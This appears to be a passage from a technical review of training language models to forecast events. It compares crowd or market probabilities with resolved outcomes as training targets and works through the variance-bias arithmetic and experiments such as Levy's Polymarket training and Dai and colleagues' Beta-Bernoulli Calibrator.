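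Nobody can count n for a real training set, because no two questions are exactly alike and a language model carries over some of what it learns from one kind to another. Lee and colleagues describe the problem as noisiness and sparsity, using the US presidential election as an example. The label is noisy because no expert could work out the exact probability of a candidate winning early in a close campaign. The data are sparse because the elections are four years apart, so eighty of them would take 320 years. Elections in other countries help, but each has its own context, so they don't count as full repeats.

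Lee and colleagues checked this reasoning with a small simulation in which they knew the event's "hidden probability". They gave the simulated market both a lasting bias and random noise, averaged N market forecasts or N outcomes, and measured how far each average was from the hidden probability. Market forecasts were more accurate at small N and outcomes at large N. The larger the market's bias, the smaller the N at which outcomes became more accurate. They did not train a model, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but does not show how a language model would behave.

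It also included a third label, the market's forecast at some point between the question date and the resolution. Their running example is a question from December about a SpaceX flight, with news of preliminary tests in February and the result in March. Suppose the tests have a 60% chance of going well, and the flight then has an 80% chance of success, or 20% if the tests go badly. The true probability in December is

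0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

If the December crowd wrongly gives the tests an 80% chance, it will forecast 68%, which is off by 12 points, and averaging over more questions won't remove that error. By February the crowd knows how the tests went and correctly forecasts either 80% or 20%. These later forecasts average 56%, and their variance of 0.086 is about a third of the outcome's 0.246. They would be a better target than the December forecasts with more than six similar questions, and a better target than outcomes with any number of questions. This assumes the crowd is right about everything except the tests. In the simulation, the intermediate forecasts did best when the market was poor at predicting the intermediate event and the number of questions was moderate.

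### Soft labels in distillation

The same trade-off arises in knowledge distillation, where a "student" model trains on the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible answer. These probabilities are called soft labels, while hard labels assign all the probability to the recorded answer. Students often learn better from soft labels, and for years there was little agreement about why.

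Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, consider an ideal teacher that knows the true probabilities. They prove that training on its labels gives an objective with the same expected value as training on hard labels, and equal or lower variance. The variances are equal only if the student's loss would be the same whichever answer came up, or if the answer was already certain. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that this follows directly from the law of total variance. That law splits the variance of an outcome into a part that the inputs explain and a part due to chance, and using the true probabilities removes the part due to chance.

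Menon and colleagues tested how much this matters using yes-or-no data generated from a formula, so they knew every true probability. They trained simple linear models on either the probabilities or the outcomes, using between 5 and 500 examples, with 100 repetitions at each size. Training on the probabilities gave clearly better accuracy when there were few examples, but the gap narrowed as the number grew.

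Real teachers, like crowds, are imperfect. For such teachers, Menon and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in the training objective, with the same two parts as the crowd's error above. One part shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples. The other depends on how far the teacher's probabilities are from the true ones, and more examples don't reduce it. They warn that the bound may be loose. An earlier version of the paper, *Why distillation helps* (2020), adds that distillation should help when the teacher's errors do less harm than having too few labelled examples.

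A more accurate teacher can therefore train a worse student. In another test with known probabilities, Menon and colleagues distorted the teacher's probabilities without moving any of them across 50%, so its accuracy stayed the same. One distortion turned 70% into 58%, and another turned it into 82%. Distortion in either direction made the students less accurate. On CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 categories, deeper teacher networks classified more images correctly, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) likewise reports that teachers closer to the true probabilities led to higher accuracy and steadier training. By this standard, a developer choosing between two sources of crowd probabilities should prefer the one with the better Brier score to the one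 that is more often on the right side of 50%.

Two differences limit the comparison between crowds and teacher models. A teacher model usually works from the same input as its student, while a crowd's forecasters have read other material. Menon and colleagues also argue that a teacher's probabilities should mainly reflect chance in the events themselves, not the teacher's own ignorance. If a crowd's probabilities haven't been extremized, they still reflect the forecasters' caution, so by this standard they are too soft as labels.

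### Combining the two signals

Averaging the outcome and the crowd probability, as Zou and colleagues did when training GPT-2, gives a mixed target of (o + c) / 2. Its expected value is p + b/2, so the bias halves from 5 points to 2.5. If the crowd's noise has nothing to do with how the event turned out, the variance is

(0.21 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.055

This is about a quarter of the outcome's variance and 5.5 times the crowd's. The table gives the expected squared error after averaging n similar questions, with the same p, bias and noise as before.

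| Similar questions | Outcomes | Crowd probabilities | Even mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2100 | 0.0125 | 0.0556 |
| 10 | 0.0210 | 0.0035 | 0.0061 |
| 50 | 0.0042 | 0.0027 | 0.0017 |
| 80 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 | 0.0007 |

The even mix is the best of the three between about 24 and 248 similar questions. An uneven mix can do better still. The best weight on the outcome is

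w = (nb² + s²) / (nb² + s² + p(1 − p))

which is about 6% for a single question, 50% for 80 and 92% for 1,000. A fixed half-and-half target therefore puts too much weight on outcomes for rare kinds of question and too little for common ones.

Similar ideas appear in the distillation literature. *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (2021) finds that the bias-variance trade-off differs between examples, and gives each soft label its own weight. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) uses the observed labels to correct the teacher's errors. The strength of the correction is adjustable because a stronger correction removes more bias but adds variance.

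Softening a label reduces its variance even if the softening adds no information. Label smoothing, a common technique that Menon and colleagues analyse in the same way, mixes the outcome with a flat 50%. In the example, an even mix of these has a variance of about 0.053, nearly the same as an even mix of the outcome and the crowd's probability, but its expected value is 40%, a bias of ten points. On rare kinds of question, the two mixes would perform about equally well. An experiment in which a mixed target beats plain outcomes therefore doesn't prove that the crowd's knowledge helped, unless it also tests a smoothed target.

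Lee and colleagues argue for using market prices together with outcomes and discuss several ways to do so. One comes from earlier work by Halawi and colleagues, who counted a prediction as correct if it equaled the market price or was up to 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any prediction from 60% to 75% was correct. If a developer used this rule as the whole reward, a model that copied the market price would always be counted as correct, so the outcomes would not correct any bias in the price.

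Another option is to keep the outcome as the reward and add a penalty for departing from the market price. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the departure by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and reducing the penalty for markets with few participants. If the outcome loss is log loss and the divergence is taken from the market's probability to the model's, this is the same as training on a weighted average of outcome and price, with equal weights when the penalty weight is 1. Adjusting the penalty is therefore a convenient way to vary the weights from question to question.

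They also suggest giving the model the market price as an input and training it on the outcome. The model then learns how often events of a given kind happen when the market is at 60%. This uses outcomes more efficiently, because the model only has to learn the crowd's bias from them, and questions that have little else in common can share a bias. If 1,000 political questions share a five-point bias, their outcomes give an estimate of it with a standard error of about 1.5 points. However, the model then needs a market price for every forecast.

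### Arithmetic answers turned into coin flips

Nobody knows the true probability, p, for real questions, so a direct test of the argument needs invented questions with known probabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) built such a test from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Levy kept the problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as the percentage chance of an event, so an answer of 40 meant a 40% chance. The model had to solve the problem to find the probability.

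Levy trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, in three ways. In the first, the reward depended on the squared distance from the true answer. In the second, Levy replaced each answer with 100 or 0 by a weighted coin flip, so the 40 became 100 with a 40% chance and 0 otherwise. In the third, the reward was only for putting the answer in the right format. The test was how often the model gave the original answer:

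| Reward | Share of correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| True probability | about 0.75 |
| Format only | about 0.675 |
| Coin flip | about 0.65 (standard deviation 0.025) |

The figure for coin flips is an average over several runs after 512 training examples. It is four standard deviations below the figure for true probabilities, which is good evidence that this model learned much less from single outcomes. Levy also concluded that the flips were usually worse than no information, but that difference is only one standard deviation. Levy also writes that true probabilities allow training that is "orders of magnitude faster", but the arithmetic experiment compares results after a fixed number of examples, so it doesn't measure speed.

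The better target in this test was the exact probability, which no crowd provides, so the result is an upper limit on what judgment-only targets could achieve in the same setting. The test also put outcome targets at a disadvantage, because it counted an answer of 41 as wrong when the correct answer was 40, although 41 would have been an excellent forecast.

There was a further handicap, which Levy recognised later. The training method was GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning that subtracts the average reward for a question's responses from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. When the target is the true probability, the division rescales every answer to a question equally and does no harm to the target. With outcomes it can reverse the lesson. Suppose the true probability is 70% and the model answers 70% once and 80% once. Under the Brier score, the 80% answer does better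 by 0.05 if the event happens and worse by 0.15 if it doesn't. On average it loses:

0.7 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.15 = −0.01

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss the same size. Because the 80% answer scores better seven times in ten, training then pushes the model toward overconfidence.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, measured the effect by training a simulated model only on the outcomes of 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each category with its own true probability. With the division, the model gave the lowest available probability to every category whose true probability was below 50% and the highest to every category above it, and its calibration error was 0.239. Without the division, the error was 0.002. With about 500 questions per category, outcomes should work well as training targets, and they did when the division was removed.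 Ye and colleagues show that on questions with more than two possible outcomes, the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between answers.

Levy writes in an October 2026 note that omitting this correction weakens the thesis's outcome-based results. It is unknown how much of the gap between 0.75 and 0.65 would remain without the division. Some of it should remain according to the variance argument, because each problem had a single flip and its own answer.

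### A synthetic crowd

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, ran a test with simulated forecasters. They generated 30,000 questions of three kinds, with average probabilities of 83%, 50% and 17%. Each kind had its own Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose two parameters set its average and width. For each question, they drew a probability from the curve, drew an outcome using that probability, and drew 1,000 "human forecasts" from the same curve. A small neural network had to estimate the curve from ten numbers describing each question.

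| Training target | Brier score | AUC | Expected calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes only | 0.194 | 0.775 | 0.053 |
| Judgments only | 0.183 | 0.780 | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.183 | 0.784 | 0.011 |

The difference of 0.011 in the Brier score is large compared with the error that training could remove. If the three kinds of question were equally common, even a forecaster who knew every average exactly would expect a score of about 0.176, so training on judgments would have removed more than half of the avoidable error. Most of the improvement was in calibration, and the AUC hardly changed. Adding outcomes to the judgments helped very little, as expected when the judgments have no bias for the outcomes to correct.

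The network trained on outcomes put the 50% questions at about 43%, which is a little puzzling because ten thousand outcomes are enough to measure an average to within about half a percentage point. The network had to learn which questions belonged together, so it may have fitted noise in individual outcomes. If so, a model may effectively average over far fewer questions than are actually alike, and crowd probabilities would keep their advantage for longer than the formula suggests.

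The simulated judgments were much better than real ones. They came from the true curve, so they were unbiased, and unlike real forecasts, they were independent of each other. The average of 1,000 such forecasts is typically within half a point of the right answer. The network also trained on the whole spread of forecasts, which contains more information than a single crowd probability. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on human forecasts being a reasonable approximation of the true distribution. When they deliberately corrupted the forecasts on real questions, random noise and underconfidence did the most damage.

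The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much crowd bias would erase the advantage of training on judgments in the synthetic result. If a model is right on average, adding the same error b to every forecast raises its Brier score by b². A crowd five points too high would therefore have raised the score for judgments from 0.183 to about 0.186, still clearly better than 0.194 for outcomes. The advantage would disappear at a bias of about 10.5 points, which is less than the 13-point gap Le found for political contracts at 70 cents.

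## Experiments that train models on crowd probabilities

The conditions in the synthetic test all favored crowd forecasts. On real questions the measured gains are much smaller, and few researchers have looked for them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists 18 ways of adapting a model to forecasting. Only two of them use human probabilities. One rewards a model for matching market prices, and the other combines crowd forecasts with outcomes.

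### Daily crowd forecasts

Zou and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments, which compared two designs. In the static design, a language model read the ten most relevant news articles from the period when a question was open and trained on the outcome. In the temporal design, the trained static model converted the best article from each day into a list of numbers. GPT-2 received these lists day by day and trained on a mixed target, the average of each day's crowd forecast and the eventual outcome. The training questions came from before mid-2021, and the test used 907 questions that resolved over the following year.

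The combined score adds the percentages correct on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, subtracts the average error on numerical ones, and halves the result. These are averages over three model sizes:

| System | Yes-or-no correct | Multiple-choice correct | Numerical error | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static, outcomes | 63.8 | 32.6 | 22.1 | 37.2 |
| Temporal, mixed target | 62.9 | 34.3 | 21.5 | 37.8 |
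| Human crowd | 92.4 | 81.0 | 8.5 | 82.5 |

The temporal models scored 0.6 points higher overall than the static models but did slightly worse on yes-or-no questions. Nearly all of the gain came from the smallest size, where the temporal model scored 35.8 and the static model 33.5. At the largest size, the static model led by 40.6 to 40.1. Zou and colleagues concluded that the crowd signal had neither helped nor harmed. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the temporal models read different articles and had more parameters (4.3 billion against 2.8 billion at the largest size).

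Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether adding the crowd's forecast to the targets helps. On a yes-or-no question, averaging the outcome (100% or 0%) with any crowd forecast gives a target of at least 50% if the event happened and at most 50% if it didn't, so the target never crosses 50%. A model could learn much better probabilities from such targets without getting more questions right.

There is some sign that this happened. On the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions combined, calibration error was 40% for the largest static model, 17% for the temporal models and 8% for the crowd. Label smoothing, which mixes outcomes with a flat 50%, might have reduced the error as much, but the experiment did not test it.

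*AutoCast++* (Yan, Seraj and colleagues, 2023) used the crowd's dated forecasts on the same questions in two other ways. It gave priority to news articles from the stages of a question's life when crowd accuracy usually improves fastest. It also added a loss term that pulls the model's internal representation of the news toward what forecasters believed at the time. The full system got 66.7% of yes-or-no questions and 43.8% of multiple-choice questions right, with a numerical error of 19.8. Without the loss term, the figures were 66.7%, 43.5% and 19.9. The paper reports that the term helped a more basic version of the system more, so better article selection may already have supplied most of what the crowd's forecasts could add.

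### Market prices as the reward

Levy prepared for an experiment on real markets with an arithmetic test, in which exact probabilities worked better than coin flips. For the market experiment, Levy took the 512 yes-or-no questions with the highest trading volume on Polymarket. A language model with web access wrote a short summary of the relevant news for each question, and Levy recorded the market price at the same time. Levy then trained Qwen models of three sizes with GRPO, using 16 responses per question. The reward for each response was the negative cross-entropy between its forecast and the market price, with a floor of −5, so the crowd's judgment was the only training target.

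The table shows the penalty against market prices, so lower is better. The trained figures average two runs for each size.

| Model | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.661 | 0.415 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.975 | 0.305 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.995 | 0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | not trained |

All three small models ended up closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic. However, Claude did only a little better than a constant forecast of 50%, which gets a penalty of 0.693 whatever the prices are. The Qwen models started out far worse than that. If the prices averaged 15%, a constant forecast of 15% would get 0.42, about the same as two of the three trained models. Levy does not compare the models with a constant forecast, so it is hard to tell how much they learned about particular questions. Xu and colleagues raise this concern about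 training in general, since it may get credit for removing a distortion in the model's answers that a simple calibrator could also have removed.

Even a model that matched the market price exactly would incur a penalty of 0.61 when the price is 30% and 0.33 when it is 10%. The penalty levelled off at between 0.3 and 0.48 for every model size. Levy concludes that the short summaries were the bottleneck, but some of the remaining penalty must come from the prices themselves. Longer summaries helped Claude considerably more than they helped the small trained models, so the small models' lead depends on all the models being given short summaries.

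The larger problem is that none of these figures measures how accurately the model predicts events. The markets hadn't resolved, and Levy used the price both to train the model and to score it. If a political contract at 70 cents is as underpriced as Le found, a model that outputs 70% gets the best possible score under Levy's measure, and one that outputs the correct 83% does worse. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a small model can learn to imitate prices, which is weaker than the claim that it can learn to forecast.

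Levy's validation set was the last 128 questions in a single pass through the 512. The model had not seen them when it made its forecasts, but they came from the same period as the training questions. Markets are often closely related, such as those on one event with several deadlines, so the first 384 questions could have included some closely related to validation questions. In the October 2026 note, Levy regrets not separating the two sets by date, but adds that this hasn't affected results in later work.

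According to the same note, four of the summaries in the main experiment accidentally included the current price or something close to it. Levy calculates that these could change the average gap between two models by at most 0.039, assuming an average over all 512 questions. If all four were among the 128 validation questions, the limit would be 0.16. That is still smaller than the lead of 0.2 to 0.3 over Claude, which had the same summaries.

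One of Levy's examples shows a weakness of training on a market price alone. A market asked whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by 11 July 2025. The summary, written in October, described missile fire on the day of the ceasefire and concluded that the market must have resolved yes. The trained model answered 100%, while the market price was 0.6%. Intercepted missiles didn't count under the market's rules, and the summary mentioned that Israel had intercepted two missiles fired after the ceasefire began. Levy found that the trained models consistently followed wrong summaries. An answer of 100% would have earned the lowest possible reward, but the market price doesn't show which sentence in the summary was wrong.

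Levy also trained models on outcomes, using resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another prediction market. Those models ended up answering 50% to everything. These runs don't show how well outcomes would have worked on the markets used for the price-trained models, because they used different questions and had the models look up old versions of Wikipedia articles in place of the summaries. They also kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a flaw that Levy later acknowledged. That flaw is known to cause overconfidence, which wouldn't explain answers of 50%, so something else probably went wrong as well.

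### Fitting a curve to the crowd

Dai and colleagues tested their approach on both real and synthetic questions, and theirs is the most informative comparison so far. They left the forecasting model unchanged and trained a second, much smaller model to correct its forecasts. This Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator takes the text of a question and a large language model's initial forecast, such as 70%, and produces a Beta distribution over the event's possible probabilities. The mean of the distribution is the corrected forecast, and its width shows how uncertain that forecast is.

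The loss has one part for the outcome and another for the human forecasts. A Beta curve with parameters α and β gives the event an overall probability equal to its mean:

m = α / (α + β)

The outcome part is therefore ordinary log loss: −log m if the event happened and −log(1 − m) if it didn't. It depends only on the mean, m. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, so they get the same loss from any outcome, although their standard deviations are 7 and 20 percentage points.

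The human part is what determines the width. It sorts the human forecasts into bins and compares the share of forecasts in each bin, hᵢ, with the share that the curve puts there, gᵢ. The loss is the KL divergence between the two:

h₁ log(h₁ / g₁) + h₂ log(h₂ / g₂) + …

This is zero if the shares match exactly. Suppose a fifth of forecasters say about 50%, three-fifths say about 60%, and a fifth say about 70%. With bins ten points wide, the loss is about 0.03 for Beta(30, 20) and 0.83 for Beta(3, 2), so training strongly favours the narrower curve, Beta(30, 20). Dai and colleagues used 100 bins and added the two parts of the loss with equal weight.

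The calibrator outputs a weighted mixture of five curves because crowds can split into camps, which a curve with a single peak can't represent. With first forecasts from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using five curves instead of one improved the Brier score from 0.145 to 0.136.

Ten people who all say 50% have the same mean as five who say 10% and five who say 90%, but the histograms are completely different. Dropping the outcome part leaves a target based only on human judgments, in a broad sense that includes how much people disagreed.

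The measure of disagreement depends on the source of the question. Metaculus supplies a histogram of individual forecasters' probabilities. Polymarket has no record of what each trader believes, so Dai and colleagues made a histogram of the market's prices from opening to close. Suppose half the forecasters believe 20%, half believe 80%, and no news arrives for a month. A Metaculus histogram would have two peaks far apart, while a market price that stayed at 50% would produce one narrow spike. If instead everyone agrees on 20% until news moves them all to 80%, the Polymarket histogram has two peaks, while a histogram of people's forecasts on any one day has a single spike. The calibrator learned a single "width" from both kinds of histogram, even though one can be wide when the other is narrow. About 58% of the training questions came from Polymarket.

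The Polymarket histograms also have a timing problem. They run until the market closes, so they include prices from after the decisive news. This shifts them toward the outcome, as it does an average price over a market's whole life, so even the judgment-only version of the loss contains some information about what happened.

### Gains over outcomes alone

The dataset has 11,355 resolved questions, 4,229 from Metaculus and 7,126 from Polymarket, mostly about politics or economics. The calibrator was trained on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025, validated on another 1,917, and tested on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the knowledge cutoff of every language model in the experiment. This is a much better separation in time than Levy's.

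| Source of first forecast | Brier, uncorrected | Brier, outcomes only | Brier, outcomes and crowd | AUC, outcomes only | AUC, outcomes and crowd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.125 | 0.732 | 0.742 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.138 | 0.135 | 0.671 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.133 | 0.684 | 0.686 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.185 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.662 | 0.673 |

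Most of the improvement over the uncorrected forecasts comes from calibrating on outcomes, and Platt scaling does nearly as well with only two fitted parameters (0.129 for Claude). Adding the crowd probabilities then improves the Brier score by 0.001 to 0.003. Across the seven language models that Dai and colleagues tested, the average gain is about 0.002 in the Brier score and 0.008 in AUC. Both measures improved for all seven models, which is somewhat reassuring, but the models share the same training and test questions, so the results aren't independent. The standard deviations, mostly 0.001 to 0.005 for the Brier score, measure variation between the five best training runs, not variation from the choice of test questions.

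Only 17% of the test events happened, so always forecasting 17% would score about 0.141. Claude's uncorrected score of 0.146 is worse than that, and the best calibrated score, 0.125, is about 11% better. Accuracy is even less informative here, since always answering "no" gets 83% right and the best calibrator gets 84%. AUC is more useful because a constant forecast gets 0.5.

The kind of improvement also differs from that in the synthetic experiment, where crowd forecasts mainly improved calibration and hardly changed discrimination. On real questions, discrimination improved for all seven language models, while calibration error fell for four and rose for three. One possible reason is that 7,824 outcomes are enough for a model to learn a general correction for overconfidence but too few to learn which questions should get higher probabilities. Crowd forecasts would then help mostly with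 the latter.

The crowd's own forecasts did better, scoring 0.061 with an AUC of 0.958. The comparison is unfair to the models because they forecast without any news, while the crowd's average on Polymarket included prices up to the close.

The key result for judgment-only training comes from varying the weights of the two parts of the loss. These runs used fixed settings, so their figures differ slightly from those above.

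| Training signal | Brier, Claude | AUC, Claude | Brier, Llama | AUC, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes only | 0.127 | 0.729 | 0.138 | 0.667 |
| Both, equal weight | 0.126 | 0.744 | 0.136 | 0.679 |
| Human forecasts only | 0.125 | 0.744 | 0.137 | 0.684 |

Leaving out the outcomes did not measurably worsen performance. The researchers also varied the weight of the human part from a tenth to ten times that of the outcome part, and Claude's Brier score stayed between 0.125 and 0.127. The variance argument implies this result if the human forecasts have little bias. The late Polymarket prices are a second explanation, since adding the outcome helps less when the target already partly reflects it.

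Dai and colleagues also checked whether the width of the curve predicts errors. They ranked the test questions by the variance of the calibrator's curve and found that Brier scores rose steadily with it, whereas the language models' stated confidence was a poor guide. Some of this relationship is automatic. The variance of a Beta curve is

m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1)

and the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast m is m(1 − m). Both are highest when the forecast is 50% and fall toward zero at the extremes, so variance would predict the Brier score even if the curve's width contained no extra information. A stricter test would compare wide and narrow curves with the same mean.

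### Fewer forecasts and worse ones

Many questions attract only a handful of forecasters, so the researchers tried using only some of the forecasts in each histogram. With 10% of the forecasts, the AUC for Claude was 0.738, more than half of the way from 0.729 with outcomes only to 0.744 with all the forecasts. The Brier score was slightly worse than with outcomes only, 0.129 against 0.127, and calibration error doubled from 0.030 to 0.061. A small crowd seems to be enough to improve the ranking of questions, but it can make the probabilities less reliable. The test removed forecasts from questions that had attracted plenty of attention, which is a milder condition than training on questions that few people cared about, where the forecasters may also have done less research.

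The researchers then corrupted the human forecasts in several ways but kept the outcome part of the loss. The second column shows what each change does to a crowd average of 20%.

| Change to the human forecasts | 20% becomes | Brier, Claude | Brier, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 0.126 | 0.136 |
| Random numbers replace a quarter | 27.5% | 0.131 | 0.144 |
| Random numbers replace half | 35% | 0.144 | 0.155 |
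| Every forecast moves halfway to 50% | 35% | 0.157 | 0.170 |
| Every forecast rises 10 points | 30% | 0.137 | 0.148 |
| Every forecast falls 10 points | 10% | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| Every forecast moves 1.5 times as far from 50% | 5% | 0.125 | 0.134 |

The random replacement that Dai and colleagues call "noise" is mostly bias in the labels. The random numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they pull every crowd average toward 50%, and this error doesn't average out. The experiment didn't test purely random error around the right value, so it doesn't contradict the prediction that a model can average out such error.

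Underconfidence worsened the scores most. When every forecast was moved halfway to 50%, the calibrated forecasts scored 0.157, worse than Claude's uncorrected 0.146 and worse than a constant forecast of 17%, even though the loss included outcomes. Claude's AUC stayed between 0.728 and 0.745 throughout because these changes largely preserve the order of the questions. Recalibrating the finished forecasts on past outcomes could presumably have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

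Two of the changes slightly improved the Brier score, but this doesn't justify distorting crowd forecasts on purpose. Pushing forecasts toward zero helps here because 83% of the test events resolved no, and it could hurt on a test set with more yes answers.

The researchers describe these as stress tests because the human forecasts on their training questions were good, with a Brier score of 0.085. But the underconfidence test, which turns 83% into 66.5%, is similar to the compression Le found in political markets, where an 83% probability is priced at about 70%. Anyone who trains on early political prices should correct them first.

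### A different exchange and a written rationale

Dai and colleagues also tested the calibrator on questions from another source, using 3,208 Kalshi questions that resolved after August 2025. More than half were about finance, whereas the training questions were mostly about politics. When applied to initial forecasts from Qwen3 32B, the calibrator improved the Brier score from 0.238 to 0.228 and the calibration error from 0.097 to 0.059. Platt scaling, fitted to the original questions, worsened the Brier score of the same forecasts to 0.251. For Qwen3 8B, the calibrator improved the Brier score from 0.258 to 0.235.

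So a correction that uses the question's text seems to transfer better than one that treats every 70% forecast the same. The comparison doesn't include a calibrator trained only on outcomes, so it's unclear whether the crowd's forecasts contributed to the transfer. The scores are also not far below the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get.

In another test, the calibrator was given only the question, without a first forecast. It scored 0.140, almost the same as a constant forecast of 17%, with an AUC of 0.650. A one-billion-parameter model trained on thousands of human forecasts therefore had some ability to rank questions by likelihood, but it couldn't produce useful probabilities without help from a stronger model.

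Adding the stronger model's written rationale to its forecast made hardly any difference. For Claude, the Brier score went from 0.126 to 0.125 and the AUC from 0.744 to 0.745. For Llama, the Brier score got worse by 0.001 and the AUC improved by 0.003. The experiment tested only rationales that a language model wrote and that the calibrator received as extra input, so it doesn't show whether human forecasters' rationales, or training a model to produce rationales, would help. The calibrator also already had the forecast that the rationale led to, and a small model may be unable to get much more out of a page of argument.

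### Merger prices and other sources of labels

Financial markets offer probabilities that nobody states directly. Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, used share prices to train a model that predicts whether announced company takeovers will go through. Suppose a buyer offers $50 a share for a company whose shares traded at $40 before the announcement, and they now trade at $48. If they would fall back to $40 when the deal failed, the market-implied probability of success is

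(48 − 40) / (50 − 40) = 80%

If they would fall to $36 instead, the same price implies about 86%. The label therefore depends on an assumption about something that usually doesn't happen. The researchers adjusted the fallback price for stock market movements and discounted cash offers for the time until the deal's expected closing, but still found that Platt scaling improved the implied probabilities.

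Their mixed target was a weighted average of the outcome and the market-implied probability seven days after the forecast. The market probability's weight was 30% at the announcement and then declined to zero. If a deal went through and its market-implied probability was 80% a week after the announcement, the target for the forecast made at the announcement would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. The later price resembles the intermediate forecasts that Lee and colleagues simulated, because it reflects a week of news that the model hasn't seen.

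On 404 deals announced between February and December 2025, the system had a class-balanced Brier score of 0.151, compared with 0.199 for recalibrated market probabilities. Class-balanced scores give failed and completed deals equal total weight, although about 84% of deals go through. They are not comparable with ordinary Brier scores, because a forecaster who knew only the 84% figure would get the best class-balanced score by predicting 50% for every deal, rather than 84%.

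The model's large lead over the market can't count as evidence for the mixed target, because the model also trained on explanations that a language model had written with knowledge of the outcome. The score worsened by 0.032 when that hindsight was removed, by 0.021 when the model was restricted to basic facts about each deal, and by 0.026 when the training data was halved. None of these comparisons isolates the contribution of the market price.

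For anyone who wants to run a cleaner experiment, labelled questions are available. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, assembled 2,256 resolved Metaculus questions with at least 100 forecasts each and set aside 65% of them for training, though they did not train a model on these themselves. Each question comes with the crowd's last forecast before resolution and a "gold confidence" label. The label isn't a crowd probability. For yes-or-no questions, the formula takes the probability P that the crowd gave to the answer that turned out to be correct, and computes

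gold confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = log₂(2P)

A crowd at 50% gets a label of 0.5, while a crowd that was completely certain and right gets the maximum, which is only 0.73. Calculating the label also requires knowing the outcome, which determines which answer P refers to. Because the labels mix crowd judgment with the outcome and are capped at 0.73, the crowd forecast that the dataset also supplies is a better training target for a developer interested in crowd judgment. However, that forecast is the last one before resolution, when much of the uncertainty may already be gone.

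Models can also be trained on market data to predict price movements rather than the probabilities of events. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on Polymarket trading records to predict how a price would move over the next hour. A model could do well at this without estimating how likely the event is. The models got the direction right 60% to 66% of the time, slightly less often than a conventional machine-learning method trained on far more examples.

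### How small the gains are

Only the experiments on Autocast questions and those with the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator allow a comparison of similar systems with and without crowd forecasts, scored on real outcomes. On Autocast questions, the mixed target closed about 1% of the gap between the static models and the crowd. In the calibrator experiments, adding crowd forecasts closed about 3% of the gap in Brier score. The crowd's access to later news inflates the second gap, but the absolute gain of 0.002 is still small. Halving the crowd's confidence worsened the score by more than ten times that amount.

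Crowd probabilities should help most when a model has few similar questions to learn from, and the experiments may also not have tested this case. To test it on real questions, researchers could train the same model on, say, 100, 1,000 and 8,000 questions with each kind of target. Neither Zou and colleagues nor Levy varied the number of questions. Dai and colleagues varied the number of forecasts per question, but not the number of questions.

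The most useful finding for developers is that a calibrator trained only on human forecasts did as well as one trained on outcomes. If that holds generally, developers can train models before questions resolve. But they would then have only early prices, not the late ones that went into the Polymarket histograms. Nobody has yet published a test on real questions in which a model trains only on prices from the day of its forecast and is then scored against outcomes.

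## Training on outcomes alone

Researchers who apply reinforcement learning to forecasting have mostly ignored the crowd's probability and rewarded models based on actual outcomes. Their results are the best evidence that models can learn from single outcomes despite the noise.

### From a resolved question to a reward

A language model's knowledge stops at some date, so developers can train it to forecast later events that have already happened. They collect questions that resolved after the model's knowledge ends, choose a forecast date for each, and hide from the model everything published after that date. One example question in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) is whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The forecast date is 3 December 2025, and the model gets summaries of ten news reports, the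 latest from 2 December.

The model then writes several responses to the same question, and a program scores each response's final probability against the outcome with a proper scoring rule. Training favours the responses that score better than the group's average.

The table shows how far the reward for each of the four responses in the first section's ceasefire example is above or below that average. The reward is the negative Brier score.

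| Forecast | Event doesn't happen | Event happens | Average if the true probability is 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | +0.129 | −0.321 | −0.006 |
| 25% | +0.076 | −0.074 | +0.031 |
| 35% | +0.016 | +0.066 | +0.031 |
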